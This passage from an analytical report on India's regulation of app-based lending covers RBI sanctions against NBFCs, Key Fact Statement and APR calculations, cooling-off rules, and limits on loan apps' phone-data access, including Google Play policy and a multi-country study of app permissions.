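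At least six of the lenders in the table had held their certificates since 2005 or earlier, long before loan apps. X10 was formerly called Abhishek Securities. This is consistent with the Enforcement Directorate's allegation that app firms rented the registrations of defunct NBFCs, although an old certificate does not prove that a company was inactive. Saha reported that the agency had asked the RBI to cancel 40 licences. The RBI has published only 14 cases, but it may have cancelled some of the 40 in bulk.

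The RBI publishes cancelled registrations in long lists. Moneylife's *RBI Cancels Registration of 35 NBFCs, Accepts Surrender by 16 Others* (2026) reports 35 cancellations in one batch, and Outlook Money reports another 150 in one announcement. IANS's *RBI cancels Certificates of Registration of 49 NBFCs* (2026) reports a further 49 through orders issued in October 2026. These totals are a poor measure of action against app lending. For the 35, the RBI gave general reasons, including that companies had not met the conditions of registration or had stopped doing NBFC business. Removing dormant companies could still help, because it leaves app firms fewer registrations to rent.

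Cancellations can be reversed. In August 2025 the RBI restored two registrations after orders from appellate authorities or courts, according to the RBI's *Press Releases*, and in January 2026 it restored Social Leasing India's registration.

**Loans and customers after cancellation.** A company that loses its registration may no longer do business as a non-banking financial institution. The RBI did not explain in any of the 14 cases what that meant for outstanding loans. A borrower with a Cashbean loan would have learned that the lender had lost its licence, but not whether to keep paying, whom to pay, or who would hold their personal data. The RBI also announced no refunds, even of interest it had called usurious or excessive.

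The app firms lost only a lending partner. The RBI does not license LSPs, so it had no registration of theirs to cancel, and in its announcements it did not bar any of X10's 31 service providers from working with another NBFC. It did name them, which lets other lenders check for those names during due diligence. This is a weak, partial substitute for the industry blacklist that the Working Group wanted, since an operator can rename an app or set up a new company. In the RBI's lists for these 13 lenders, no name appears under more than one lender.

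### The bans on new lending

On 15 November 2023, the RBI ordered Bajaj Finance to stop new lending through two products, "eCOM" and "Insta EMI Card", because it had not given their borrowers a KFS. The RBI also found fault with the KFS on the company's other digital loans, but let those continue. The order is the heaviest sanction in the published cases that the RBI based on the digital-lending guidelines themselves. Bajaj Finance later told the stock exchange that the RBI had lifted the restriction, according to Board Stewardship's *RBI lifts the eCOM and Insta EMI Card Ban of Bajaj Finance*.

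On 17 October 2024, eleven months after the Bajaj order, the RBI used the same power to bar four NBFCs from making any new loans. Asirvad Micro Finance and Arohan Financial Services are microfinance lenders, which make small loans to low-income households. DMI Finance lends to consumers and small businesses, and Navi Finserv offers home and personal loans. The bans took effect at the close of business on 21 October to let the companies finish transactions already under way. The RBI stated that they could still service existing customers and collect debts, which it had not stated when it cancelled registrations.

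The RBI sets no upper limit on loan interest rates, according to a summary of the case by the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. NBFCs have what the RBI calls "regulatory freedom" to set their own prices, but its rules require those prices to be fair and not excessive. According to the RBI's *Action against select NBFCs including NBFCs-MFIs* (2024), it acted against the four companies mainly because they had broken these rules. It based this finding on their weighted average lending rate, which counts each loan in proportion to its size, and their spread, which is the gap between that rate and what the company pays for its own funds.

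Suppose an NBFC has ₹60 crore of loans at 20 per cent and ₹40 crore at 35 per cent. Its weighted average rate is 26 per cent, and if it borrows at 11 per cent, its spread is 15 percentage points. The RBI found both the average rate and the spread excessive at the four companies, but it did not publish either figure or the level it would accept. An average can also hide the most expensive loans, as the 26 per cent here hides the loans at 35 per cent. The RBI's inspectors also examined the companies on site and said that unfair pricing was a particular concern for small loans.

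**The income ground.** Before making a microfinance loan, a lender must assess the household's income and take account of its existing and proposed monthly repayments. The RBI found failures on both counts. It also found:

- evergreening, in which a lender keeps a bad loan looking healthy, for example by refinancing it
- problems with loans against gold
- missing disclosures on interest rates and fees
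- outsourcing of core financial services

The RBI said the companies had "variously" broken these rules, which leaves unclear which company broke which ones. The RBI did not cite the digital-lending guidelines, and its order was about the companies' lending in general rather than their apps.

Business Standard's *RBI bars Navi Finserv, 3 other NBFCs from sanctioning and disbursing loans* reports that Shaktikanta Das, then the RBI's governor, had already cautioned NBFCs about excessive returns, high interest and processing fees, and frivolous penalties in a monetary policy statement earlier in October. The RBI says it had been raising the issue with lenders for months.

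To get the bans lifted, each company had to satisfy the RBI that it had corrected its pricing, risk management, customer service and complaints handling. Navi's ban lasted 42 days, until 2 December 2024. Arohan's lasted 74 days, and Asirvad's and DMI's 79 days, until 8 January 2025. The RBI's *Removal of supervisory restrictions*, on Navi, and its *Removal of supervisory restrictions* (2025), on Asirvad and DMI, both cite the companies' own submissions, their new processes and systems, and their commitment to fair pricing as reasons for lifting the bans. The RBI did not publish the companies' new rates or mention refunds for existing borrowers.

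This approach lets the RBI take a lender's costs into account. A very small loan costs nearly as much to process as a larger one, so it would be hard to set a single cap that suits both. The bans also took new business away from the companies immediately, without a long argument over a fine. But a lender cannot know in advance what price counts as "excessive", and a borrower comparing two offers cannot tell whether either is unlawful. The Working Group had declined to recommend a hard cap on the APR, and the RBI's 2024 orders show that it can act on prices without one. Nobody outside the RBI can check, though, whether it would treat another lender with the same spread the same way.

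### Fines

The fines are small. One lakh is 100,000, and most of the published fines on app lenders have been for a few lakh rupees.

The RBI fined Pinnacle Capital Solutions, an NBFC in Jharkhand, ₹2 lakh for paying out loans through a third party's account and for issuing, without permission, a credit line that resembled a credit card (RBI, 2025). Ten months later it fined the same company ₹1 lakh for accepting a default loss guarantee above the 5 per cent cap (RBI, 2026). The RBI did not say when the breaches happened, so Pinnacle may not have broken the rules again after the first fine. The RBI measured the guarantee against the outstanding loans, whereas its current rules use the amount disbursed, which is larger once borrowers start repaying.

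In February 2026 the RBI fined Navi ₹3.80 lakh, the value of 38 loans of ₹10,000, for contacting borrowers about overdue loans after 7 p.m. and before 8 a.m., and for not following proper procedure when messaging them. The fine was based on an inspection of the company's position on 31 March 2024 (RBI, 2026), more than 22 months before the order and several months before the lending ban, so it is not evidence that Navi broke the rules again after the ban.

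The RBI fined Early Salary Services, a lender in Pune, ₹3.20 lakh for having no internal audit system for its outsourced work, according to Adda247's *RBI Imposes Monetary Penalty On Four Co-operative Banks And One NBFC*. Other recent fines on NBFCs were for more general breaches. The RBI fined Dhani Loans and Services ₹2.70 lakh in July over how it classified its assets (RBI, 2026) and Northern Arc Capital ₹6.20 lakh in August over its accounts and its internal ombudsman (RBI, 2026).

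### Which rules the RBI has enforced

| Duty | Heaviest published sanction |
|---|---|
| Keep core lending functions in the lender's own hands | Cancellation |
| Do not harass borrowers | Cancellation |
| Do not charge excessive interest | Cancellation |
| Keep customer information confidential | Cancellation, together with other breaches |
| Give the borrower a KFS | Ban on new loans under two products |
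| Pay loans directly into the borrower's account | Fine of ₹2 lakh, together with another breach |
| Keep loss guarantees within 5 per cent | Fine of ₹1 lakh |
| Do not read the borrower's contact list | None in these cases |
| Offer a cooling-off period | None in these cases |
| Report every app loan to a credit bureau | None in these cases |
| Show all matching offers; report apps for the public list | None in these cases |

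The RBI has reserved its heaviest sanctions for companies that largely gave up control of their lending, overcharged borrowers or harassed them. It has lightly punished breaches of the more precise rules on payments and guarantees, although inspectors can prove these from bank records. The most striking gap is that no published sanction is for reading contact lists, which collectors relied on in the abuses that led to the rules. The confidentiality findings against Acemoney and Star Finserv concerned how the lenders protected or shared information, rather than what the apps took from phones.

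An empty row does not mean that lenders comply or that the RBI has not checked. TaxGuru, an Indian site on tax and company law, notes that the RBI settles many inspection findings through supervisory letters or correction plans, without a public order. The duties to show all matching offers and to report apps are also recent. Dhani was fined about 15 months after the date its inspection covered, and Navi after 22. At that pace, a routine inspection of a lender's position in March 2026, the first financial year-end after the 2025 Directions, would not lead to a published fine until about mid-2027.

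### Redress and the Ombudsman's figures

The RBI has not announced repayments to borrowers in any of these cases. When it fines a company, it says that its action is "not intended to pronounce upon the validity of any transaction or agreement" with customers. A borrower whose loan broke the rules therefore has to seek compensation separately. Under the ombudsman scheme the RBI introduced in 2026, a customer can receive up to ₹33 lakh for proven financial loss and poor service, according to IANS's *RBI Ombudsman Scheme allows compensation of up to Rs 33 lakh* (2026).

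The Ombudsman's latest annual report, released on 2 December 2026, covers the year to March 2026 under the previous scheme (EconoTimes, *RBI Releases Annual Report of the Ombudsman Scheme, 2025-26*, 2026). The 24 Ombudsman offices received 367,855 complaints, up 24 per cent in a year. Complaints against NBFCs rose 43.5 per cent to 62,962 (IANS, *Complaints against NBFCs jump 43.54 per cent in FY 26*, 2026), accounting for more than a quarter of the overall increase. Banks still attract 79 per cent of all complaints, according to the headline of Business Standard's *Banks account for 79% of RBI Ombudsman complaints; NBFC grievances rise* (2026).

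Loans and advances were the largest category, with about 118,000 complaints, or 32 per cent of the total. The category includes every kind of loan from every kind of institution, so a dispute over a bank mortgage counts the same as one over a seven-day app loan. The RBI's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25* (2025) breaks complaints down by place, type of complainant, type of institution and category, among other things, but none of its main headings separates loans made through an app from loans made at a branch.

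The rise in complaints against NBFCs could reflect worse conduct, more borrowers or wider knowledge of the scheme. The totals include complaints that the Ombudsman later rejected, and they exclude borrowers who never complained or whose lender settled the matter first. They also miss most of the harm from unregistered apps, because the Ombudsman deals with institutions the RBI supervises. For lending apps, the complaints that the Sachet portal received in 2020 and early 2021 are a more direct measure than the Ombudsman's headline figures for 2025-26.

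## The Key Fact Statement and the annual percentage rate

In November 2023 the RBI stopped Bajaj Finance from lending through two products because the company had not given their borrowers a KFS. The RBI relies heavily on the KFS because it does not regulate NBFCs' interest rates. A borrower's first protection against most high-cost loans is seeing the cost in time to decline.

### What the borrower must see, and when

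The RBI's *Key Facts Statement (KFS) for Loans & Advances*, a circular of 15 April 2024, set the present form of the statement and replaced separate requirements for bank loans, microfinance and app loans. Lenders had to use the form for every new retail or small-business term loan from 1 October 2024, whether they lent through an app or at a branch. Credit-card balances are exempt. For NBFCs, the same requirements are now in the Responsible Business Conduct Directions, which the RBI last updated on 1 July 2026.

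The form has two parts. Part one lists the loan amount, the term, the instalments, the interest rate, each fee, the APR, and the charges that apply only if something changes or goes wrong. Part two gives the contract clauses on recovery agents and complaints, the complaints officer's phone number and email address, and whether the lender may transfer the loan. For an app loan, it also gives the cooling-off period and the details of any LSP that may approach the borrower to collect the debt. The lender can give a generic email address for complaints if it responds within one working day.

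The KFS is one of several disclosures that the RBI requires over the life of an app loan from an NBFC:

| Stage | What the borrower must receive |
|---|---|
| Comparing offers in an app that works with several lenders | Each matching lender's name, loan amount, term, APR, monthly repayment and penal charges, with a link to its KFS |
| Applying | The interest rate, and the lender's reasons for charging different rates to different categories of borrower |
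| Before signing | The KFS, with a worksheet for the APR and a repayment schedule |
| On signing | Digitally signed copies of the KFS, loan summary, sanction letter, terms and privacy policies, by email or text message |
| Reminder after a missed payment | The penal charge that applies |
| Before a recovery agent makes contact | The agent's particulars, by email or text message |

The signed copies must be on the NBFC's letterhead. This gives a borrower who has seen only an app's brand name a document that identifies the lender, which is useful in a complaint. The duties around recovery agents may soon change, because the RBI has issued new loan-recovery rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *No threats, abuses or social media harassment* (2026).

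The lender must write the KFS in a language the borrower understands, explain it, and obtain the borrower's acknowledgement that they have understood it. The RBI does not specify how an app should explain the form. Digital NBFCs approved 3.4 crore (34 million) loans between April and June 2026, worth ₹64,656 crore and averaging about ₹19,000, according to Business Standard's *Personal loan sanctions hit Rs 2.99 trillion in Q1FY27* (2026). At more than 370,000 loans a day, software has to do most of the explaining.

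After a lender issues a KFS, its offer stays open for at least three working days if the loan runs for seven days or more, and for one working day if the loan is shorter. If the borrower accepts in that time, the terms bind the lender. The lender also may not charge any fee that is missing from the KFS "without explicit consent of the borrower". This exception weakens the rule because an app can ask for consent with a single button, including when the borrower has just missed a payment and wants more time.

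The duty to explain differences in price predates scoring models but applies to them. An NBFC's board must adopt an interest rate model that accounts for cost of funds, margin and a risk premium. The lender must disclose how it grades risk and why it charges some categories of borrower more. A lender that prices loans with a machine-learning score must therefore explain its approach to categories of borrower, but the rule does not entitle the worker in Pune to know which facts raised the rate on a particular loan. It is much narrower than the duties to explain automated refusals in the European Union and the United States.

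### How the APR works

Lenders calculate the APR from the money the borrower actually receives. If a borrower receives an amount A and repays P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ at monthly intervals, the monthly cost is the rate r that makes the repayments worth exactly A today:

A = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + … + Pₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

The circular's worked example is a loan of ₹20,000 over 24 months at 15 per cent a year. The lender deducts ₹400 in fees, of which ₹160 goes to a third party such as an insurer, so the borrower receives ₹19,600 and repays about ₹970 a month. The monthly rate on these cash flows is 1.4225 per cent, and the RBI multiplies it by 12 to get its published APR of 17.07 per cent. Compounding the monthly rate would give about 18.5 per cent. The circular calls its figure an "effective annualized interest rate", which usually means a compounded rate, so a lender that followed the label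 instead of the example's arithmetic would get a different APR for the same loan.

The same method works for much shorter loans, such as these two invented examples. The first resembles the abusive loans of 2020 and 2021: an app advertises ₹5,000, deducts ₹1,750 and requires repayment of ₹5,000 in seven days. The second is more ordinary: ₹10,000 for a month at 3 per cent, with a ₹300 processing fee deducted at the start.

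| | Seven-day loan | One-month loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount advertised | ₹5,000 | ₹10,000 |
| Deducted at the start | ₹1,750 | ₹300 |
| Received | ₹3,250 | ₹9,700 |
| Repaid | ₹5,000 | ₹10,300 |
| Total cost | ₹1,750 | ₹600 |
| Cost as a share of money received | 53.8% | 6.19% |
| Periods in a year | 52 | 12 |
| APR | about 2,800% | about 74% |

The seven-day app charges ₹1,750 for a single week, which is 53.8 per cent of the ₹3,250 the borrower received. The operator could describe the charge as 35 per cent by measuring it against ₹5,000, an amount the borrower never had.

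The one-month loan is the more useful test of disclosure because nothing about it looks alarming. A borrower who hears "3 per cent a month" may reasonably think of 36 per cent a year. The fee is as large as the interest, which doubles the annual cost to 72 per cent of the advertised amount. The annual percentage rate is about two points higher than that because the borrower received only ₹9,700.

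The RBI's only worked example has monthly instalments, so a lender offering seven-day loans has to decide how many weeks to count in a year. The choice makes little difference, since the rate for the seven-day loan is 2,808 per cent with a 365-day year and 2,769 per cent with a 360-day year. Compounding would raise the rate to more than 500 billion per cent, a figure no borrower could use. In August 2026 the RBI proposed to standardise how lenders charge interest, including how they count days, as The Pioneer's *RBI drafts new lending norms, protect borrowers* (2026) reports.

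A fixed fee raises the APR far more on a short loan than on a long one. Here is the same ₹10,000, at the same 3 per cent a month and with the same ₹300 fee, repaid over different terms in equal instalments:

| Term | APR | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 74% | ₹600 |
| 3 months | 55% | ₹906 |
| 12 months | 42% | ₹2,355 |

The loan with the lowest APR costs the most in rupees because the borrower keeps the money for longer. Both columns are correct, but a borrower who could repay next month and picks the lowest APR would spend nearly four times as much. The RBI requires apps that show offers from several lenders to display the APR and the monthly repayment. It does not require them to show the total cost, and it lets them rank offers by any measure they have published in advance. The KFS gives the amount received and the total to repay in its APR worksheet, not in the main part of the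 form.

### What the APR leaves out

The RBI's circular requires the APR to include "all charges which are levied" by the lender. However, the form lists charges for late payment, early repayment and switching between fixed and floating rates in a separate row after the APR, and the worked example includes none of them. This is reasonable because nobody knows at signing whether the borrower will pay late.

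Leaving late charges out of the annual percentage rate makes little difference for a two-year loan. If the borrower in the RBI's ₹20,000 example paid one late charge of ₹500 halfway through, the yearly cost would rise from about 17 to about 19 per cent. The omission is serious for a one-month loan. If the borrower of ₹10,000 repays ten days late, and the lender adds a ₹500 late charge and ₹103 of further interest at the ordinary rate, the total cost comes to ₹1,203 for 40 days. That is about 112 per cent a year, compared with the 74 per cent in the KFS.

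The RBI requires lenders to impose late charges as a separate penalty, not as an increase in the interest rate, and bars them from charging interest on the penalty. The penalty must be reasonable and may apply only to the amount in default. But the RBI has set no maximum, and restricting the penalty to the amount in default does little for a borrower whose loan has a single repayment, because the whole debt is in default after a missed due date.

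The KFS leaves a bigger gap when a loan is extended. If the borrower of the seven-day loan cannot find ₹5,000 and pays ₹1,750 for each of three extra weeks, they pay ₹10,250 in total, including the final ₹5,000, for the ₹3,250 they originally received. Even if the lender issues a new KFS every week, each one shows roughly the same APR, and none shows the ₹7,000 in accumulated charges that mostly makes up the Working Group's "debt treadmill".

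The 2024 form also lets lenders state their fees without tax, which is a smaller omission. If the tax on the ₹300 fee were 18 per cent and the lender deducted that too, the true cost of the one-month loan would be about 81 per cent.

The APR includes insurance and legal charges that the lender collects for third parties, which a lender might otherwise try to exclude. A separate rule bars LSPs from charging borrowers directly, which prevents the most obvious remaining way of keeping charges out of the APR.

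### The cooling-off period

During the cooling-off period, a borrower can exit a signed loan without penalty by repaying the principal and "the proportionate APR". In a footnote to its April 2024 KFS circular, the RBI cut the minimum cooling-off period for loans of a week or longer from three days to one, which was already the minimum for shorter loans. The 2025 Directions kept the one-day minimum.

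The RBI's reason was the new period for which a KFS offer must stay open, which has almost the same lengths as the old cooling-off periods. In effect, it moved the borrower's time for reflection from after the signature to before it. That is sensible in principle, because refusing a loan is easier than undoing one. But borrowers can accept an offer in thirty seconds even if it stays open for three working days, and people who need money before payday often will. They are also the most likely to look properly at the terms only after the money has arrived.

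Leaving a loan can also be expensive. Since 2025 the RBI has expressly allowed lenders to keep "a reasonable one-time processing fee" if they disclosed it in the KFS. Suppose the borrower of the one-month loan finds a cheaper loan the next day. A day's interest is ₹10, so if the lender keeps the ₹300 fee, leaving costs ₹310. That is more than half the cost of keeping the loan for the full month, and equals a yearly rate of more than 1,100 per cent on ₹9,700 held for one day.

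Read literally, the rule permits slightly more. The APR already includes the processing fee, so one day's share of the full ₹600 cost is ₹20, half of it interest and half fee. A lender that collects this ₹20 and also keeps the ₹300 fee charges ₹320 in total, counting ₹10 of the fee twice. The double counting is trivial, but the retained fee matters because without it the borrower would pay only ₹20 to leave.

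On the seven-day loan, how much the borrower saves by leaving early depends on what the lender calls the ₹1,750. If it is interest, a borrower who leaves after one day owes one-seventh of it, or ₹250. If it is a processing fee and the lender keeps it all, the borrower saves nothing. The RBI would presumably not consider such a fee reasonable, but it has not given a figure or percentage for what is.

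### Does disclosure change what people borrow?

The Key Fact Statement can have an effect only if lenders give it to borrowers, and the Bajaj Finance order showed that even a large lender may fail to do so. The order concerned one company, so we cannot tell from it how common the failure is.

High prices have persisted since the KFS was introduced. Business Today's *Interest rates of 200 700%* (2026), published 20 months after the form became compulsory for all retail term loans, describes reports of effective rates between 200 and 700 per cent on instant-loan apps, with short repayment periods. These reports are weak evidence against disclosure, because unregistered apps do not have to issue a KFS. A high APR on a very short loan can also amount to a modest charge in rupees. Borrowing ₹5,000 for a week costs ₹192 at 200 per cent a year and ₹671 at 700 per cent, both well below the ₹1,750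 in the invented example.

In the best-known experiment on disclosure for small, short loans, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse worked with a national chain of US payday lenders, whose loans fall due on the borrower's next payday. Some customers received their cash in envelopes printed with cost information. One version compared the APR of a payday loan with the rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards. Another showed the dollar fees for renewing the loan for up to three months, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card. Customers who saw the dollar fees were about a tenth less likely to take payday loans over the following four months. The APR comparison had a weaker effect.

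If the result carries over to India, the KFS gives most prominence to the less effective number. The APR has its own row in the main table, but the form has no row for the cost of repeated borrowing. The result may not carry over fully, because the experiment informed shop customers who had already taken a loan and influenced their later borrowing, whereas an Indian borrower sees the KFS on a phone while applying. App lenders could test this more cheaply than shops can. A lender could show half its applicants a first line such as "You receive ₹9,700 and repay ₹10,300", show the other half the standard form, and compare how many go ahead and how many repay on time. The RBI made the form compulsory for all lenders from the same date, which left no comparison group for measuring its effect.

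### Disclosure or a price cap

The Working Group declined to recommend a hard cap on the APR, and the RBI has kept to that position, although it has punished individual lenders for excessive pricing.

The best argument against a cap is that lenders must charge high annual rates on short loans to recover their losses. Suppose one borrower in twenty never repays anything. The lender must then collect ₹105.26 from each of the other nineteen for every ₹100 lent. On a one-year loan with a single repayment, that is a rate of 5.3 per cent. On a seven-day loan it is about 274 per cent a year, before the lender has paid for staff, identity checks or its own borrowing. A cap of 36 per cent would allow a charge of about ₹35 on ₹5,000 for a week. No lender could cover its costs at that price, so the cap would in effect ban the loan, and some people who wanted it would turn to unregistered apps that ignore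 caps and disclosure rules. With disclosure, a borrower who has a good reason to pay ₹200 for a week's credit can still do so.

Supporters of a cap can reply that disclosure helps only borrowers who read the form, understand it and have another option. Many people who borrow ₹5,000 for a week have no other option. Even in the American experiment, the most effective message reduced borrowing by only about a tenth. A cap also protects people who sign without reading, and an inspector can check compliance with simple arithmetic, which isn't possible under the RBI's present standard. As for the default argument, a lender that loses one loan in twenty every week may be choosing its borrowers badly, and a cap would push it to choose better or lend for longer.

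A cap can limit a loan's daily cost instead of setting a low yearly rate. Since 2015 Britain has limited the cost of payday loans, including fees, to 0.8 per cent of the amount borrowed per day, and total charges to the amount borrowed. For the seven-day loan, on which the borrower received ₹3,250, the daily limit would allow charges of about ₹182 instead of ₹1,750. The one-month loan, at ₹600, would be far below its limit of about ₹2,300. The ceiling on total charges would also stop the cycle of repeated extensions, which the APR does not capture. With such a limit in place, the KFS could be used for what it does better, helping people choose between tolerable loans. The limit would not affect lenders outside the RBI's reach.

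Automated pricing strengthens the case for going beyond individual disclosure. A borrower's KFS shows only one price, so if a model sets a different price for each applicant, two people with similar finances could receive very different APRs without knowing it. Publishing the prices lenders actually charge would help. NBFCs must already display the minimum, maximum and average interest rates on their microfinance loans. *RBI Proposes Wider Loan Rate Disclosure Norms* (Syed, 2026) reports the RBI's proposal of 8 December 2026 that banks publish actual rates every month for each category of loan, including personal loans, from 1 April 2027. Borrowers would see the range and the weighted average. However, the proposal is for banks, and the figures would be interest rates, not APRs, so the one-month loan above would appear at 36 per cent.

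## Limits on phone data and on debt collection

A borrower who has read the KFS and accepted the price can still miss a payment. How the debt is then collected depends partly on what the app has copied from the borrower's phone. The RBI's digital-lending rules limit the data an app may take, and its recovery rules, which it rewrote in August 2026, limit what collectors may do.

### Why lenders wanted the contact list

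Suing over a ₹5,000 loan can easily cost more than the loan, while a message to the borrower's employer costs almost nothing and can bring in the money the same day. Lenders therefore used the contact list in place of both collateral and the courts. This was worse for the borrower than ordinary collateral, because a pawnbroker returns the gold on repayment, but a borrower cannot retrieve a list that the lender has already copied. The people on the list had also not agreed to any part of the arrangement.

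*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study of 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan apps in India, found that collectors pursued debts as small as ₹2,000 by sending sensitive information to borrowers' contacts on WhatsApp, harassing those contacts and visiting homes. Participants with bad experiences felt ashamed and were less likely to tell friends or seek help, so the complaints that reached the RBI in 2020 and 2021 probably understate the problem.

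Apps also took data from people who never got a loan. Akgul, Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2024), in *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews*, analysed 12 million privacy-related Google Play reviews. Many reviewers in India, Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand accused loan apps of stealing their data or asked for it to be deleted. Most of the deletion requests the researchers read by hand came from people whose loan applications had failed. They also cite a study of 20 people in Kenya that reported loan apps calling the contacts of people who had not applied at all.

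Lenders also used phone data for credit scoring. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) note in *The Cost of Convenience* that many apps' privacy policies describe collecting such data as "creditworthiness assessment", even where regulations prohibit its collection. Credolab, a scoring firm, concedes in its guide for lenders, *Google Play Personal Loans Policy*, that losing phone data can weaken models that relied on it. But the firm, which has a commercial reason to be optimistic, maintains that lenders can preserve their models' predictive performance.

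A contact list that a lender copies for its scoring model is also available to its debt collectors, so scoring and coercion are hard to separate in practice. This is the best argument for banning access outright, because a rule that limited only how lenders use the data would depend on what they did with it later, on their own servers.

### Bans and consent duties

Under the RBI's 2025 Directions, whose text the NBFC rulebook largely repeats, an app may collect only the data it needs, with the borrower's prior and explicit consent and an audit trail. Even with consent, the app must not access "file and media, contact list, call logs, telephony functions, etc." It may use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, to sign up the borrower and check their identity.

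The RBI also regulates what happens after data leaves the phone. Here is how far someone without access to the lender's systems could check each rule:

| Rule | Type | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No access to files, contacts, call logs or telephony | Ban, even with consent | Mostly, from the permissions the app declares |
| Camera, microphone and location once, for sign-up and identity checks | Consent, within a limit | Partly, by running the app and watching when it uses them |
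| No collecting or storing of biometric data unless the law allows it | Ban with an exception | Partly |
| LSP may store only basic details such as name and address | Ban with an exception | No |
| Data stored only on servers in India; data processed abroad deleted there and returned within 24 hours | Ban | Only the first server the app contacts |
| Any other data only as needed, with recorded consent | Consent | The consent screen, but not the need or the record |
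| No sharing with third parties without consent, unless the law requires it | Consent | Only transfers made directly from the phone |
| Borrower may refuse, withdraw consent and have data deleted | Consent | Whether the option exists, but not whether deletion happens |

The ban on access is the easiest to check because every Android app contains a file, the manifest, that lists the permissions the app may request. An app that does not declare the contacts permission cannot ordinarily read the contact list, and anyone with a copy of the app can inspect the manifest without the lender's help. Checking what an LSP keeps on its servers requires an inspector with access to them.

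The consent duties have other weaknesses. The RBI doesn't define "need-based", so the lender makes the first judgement about what data it needs. A borrower who needs money before payday will probably agree to most requests. The right to deletion has no deadline, and deletion cannot be complete because the lender must report every loan to a credit bureau and keep records for audit.

Under the 24-hour rule, a lender can send an application to a scoring model on a foreign server, but the scoring firm must then delete its foreign copy. This prevents the firm from building up a store of Indian borrowers' records abroad. The RBI's text covers data but does not mention models trained on it. A firm that deletes the records but keeps a model trained on them could argue that it has complied.

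Text messages are another uncertain case. They include bank alerts, which reveal a borrower's income and spending, and they show whom the borrower talks to. The RBI's list of banned resources doesn't name text messages, although its "etc." might cover them. Pakistan's rules do name them, according to Akanji and colleagues.

The lender's chief compliance officer, or another official chosen by its board, must certify that each app's data collection and storage comply with the rules. If a certificate were false, the RBI would at least have a named person to question, although it has not yet published a penalty for reading contact lists.

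### Google's rules for loan apps

The RBI banned access to contacts in September 2022. In April 2023 Google's *Policy announcement* (2023) barred loan apps in its Play Store worldwide from accessing users' contacts or photos. Google's ban took effect on 31 May 2023, according to Conventus Law.

The store's ban complements the RBI's because it applies to the app's developer, whether or not there is a regulated lender behind the app. Google can also refuse an app before anyone installs it, while the RBI usually acts after the harm. Google's policy covers firms that only find customers for lenders, and even loan calculators. Google's *Financial Services* policy now lists eight prohibited permissions, and they don't match the RBI's list exactly:

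| Phone data | RBI | Google's loan-app policy |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Banned | Banned |
| Stored photos, videos and files | Banned | Banned |
| Call logs | Banned | Not listed |
| Precise location | Allowed once, with consent | Banned |
| List of all installed apps | Not named | Banned |
| Text messages | Not named | Not listed |
| Camera and microphone | Allowed once, with consent | Not listed |

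When Google announced its ban, Conventus Law questioned whether it was compatible with the identity checks that the RBI allows. The conflict looks smaller in the current text, because an app can photograph a borrower's face or identity card without reading the photos already on the phone, and Google bans precise location but does not list approximate location. A lender that wants an exact position for its identity check still cannot get it through a Play Store loan app, even though the RBI would allow it.

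Google and the RBI also define loan apps differently. Google's 2023 announcement covered apps with "the primary functionality" of providing or facilitating personal loans, whereas the RBI's definition of a DLA includes apps in which lending is one of several functions. A payments app may read contacts so that users can send money to friends. If it also offers loans from a regulated lender, it would seem to break the RBI's ban as written, which makes no exception for other uses, though the RBI may not have intended this.

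Google has since tightened the rules for all apps. In April 2026 it announced that apps built for Android 17 or later may request the whole contact list only if a tool that lets the user pick individual contacts is not enough. This policy will be introduced on 28 October 2026, according to Google's list of policy deadlines. From 27 January 2027, Google will also stop accepting account verification by phone call as a reason for reading call logs. These changes matter most for apps that offer loans as a secondary service, because Google already bans dedicated loan apps from reading contacts.

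Google's policies don't cover the other app stores where the Working Group found loan apps, or app files that operators send to borrowers as links. Within the Play Store, Google also ties its rules to the RBI's by requiring loan apps to appear on the RBI's public list. Existing apps had until 28 January 2026 to do so, according to Google's *Personal Loans in India*.

### What tests of loan apps have found

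Akanji and colleagues tested 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Regulators' registers listed 342 of them as approved, and the rest had been struck off or put on a watchlist. The researchers used language models to translate each country's rules into a list of banned Android permissions, checked the lists against those of two human experts, and compared them with each app's manifest. These are the results for the approved apps:

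| Country | Approved apps | Broke national rules | Broke Google's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Kenya | 32 | 13 | 15 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 92 | 69 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 56 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 342 | 141 | 147 |

(The paper's totals vary slightly from passage to passage, which doesn't affect the picture.)

About 41 per cent of approved apps requested a permission that their regulator had banned, compared with 51 per cent of the apps that regulators had struck off or were watching. Approval was evidently a weak guide to what data an app could read. The violations were in the apps' manifests, so regulators could have found them with an automated check before approval.

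The count of zero violations in Indonesia is weak evidence of compliance. The country's rules rely on consent and do not ban any permission outright, so a check of app manifests could not find any violations. The researchers also ran the 26 Indonesian apps that broke Google's rules and saw none of them take contacts, messages, call logs or stored files at launch, but they could not see whether the apps obtained proper consent later. A regulator that relies on consent cannot use a manifest check, the easiest test available, to find violations.

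An app can declare a permission it never uses, so the researchers also examined the code and ran the riskier apps. They found 166 apps whose code could send sensitive data from the phone to a server. Of these, 14 could send contacts and 59 could send location. Of the 148 that ran on the test phone, 37 began sending data as soon as they were opened and granted permissions, before the user had registered. Most of these sent the phone's location, and six sent several kinds of data, including contacts and text messages.

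The 37 apps are a quarter of those that ran but under 9 per cent of the whole sample, because the researchers ran only apps they already suspected. But they stopped before registration to avoid inventing borrowers, so the test missed any data an app takes during an application or after a missed payment, when a collector would most want it. After the researchers reported their findings, Google removed 93 apps.

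They left out India because they found no public register of its apps when they collected their data in July 2025, so their results are indirect evidence about India. An Indian NBFC can lose its registration over an app, which may make lenders more careful, but lenders in the other countries that required approval faced broadly the same risk. A simple test of whether the ban has worked would be to repeat the Working Group's 2021 count of apps that asked for contacts, using the apps now on the RBI's list.

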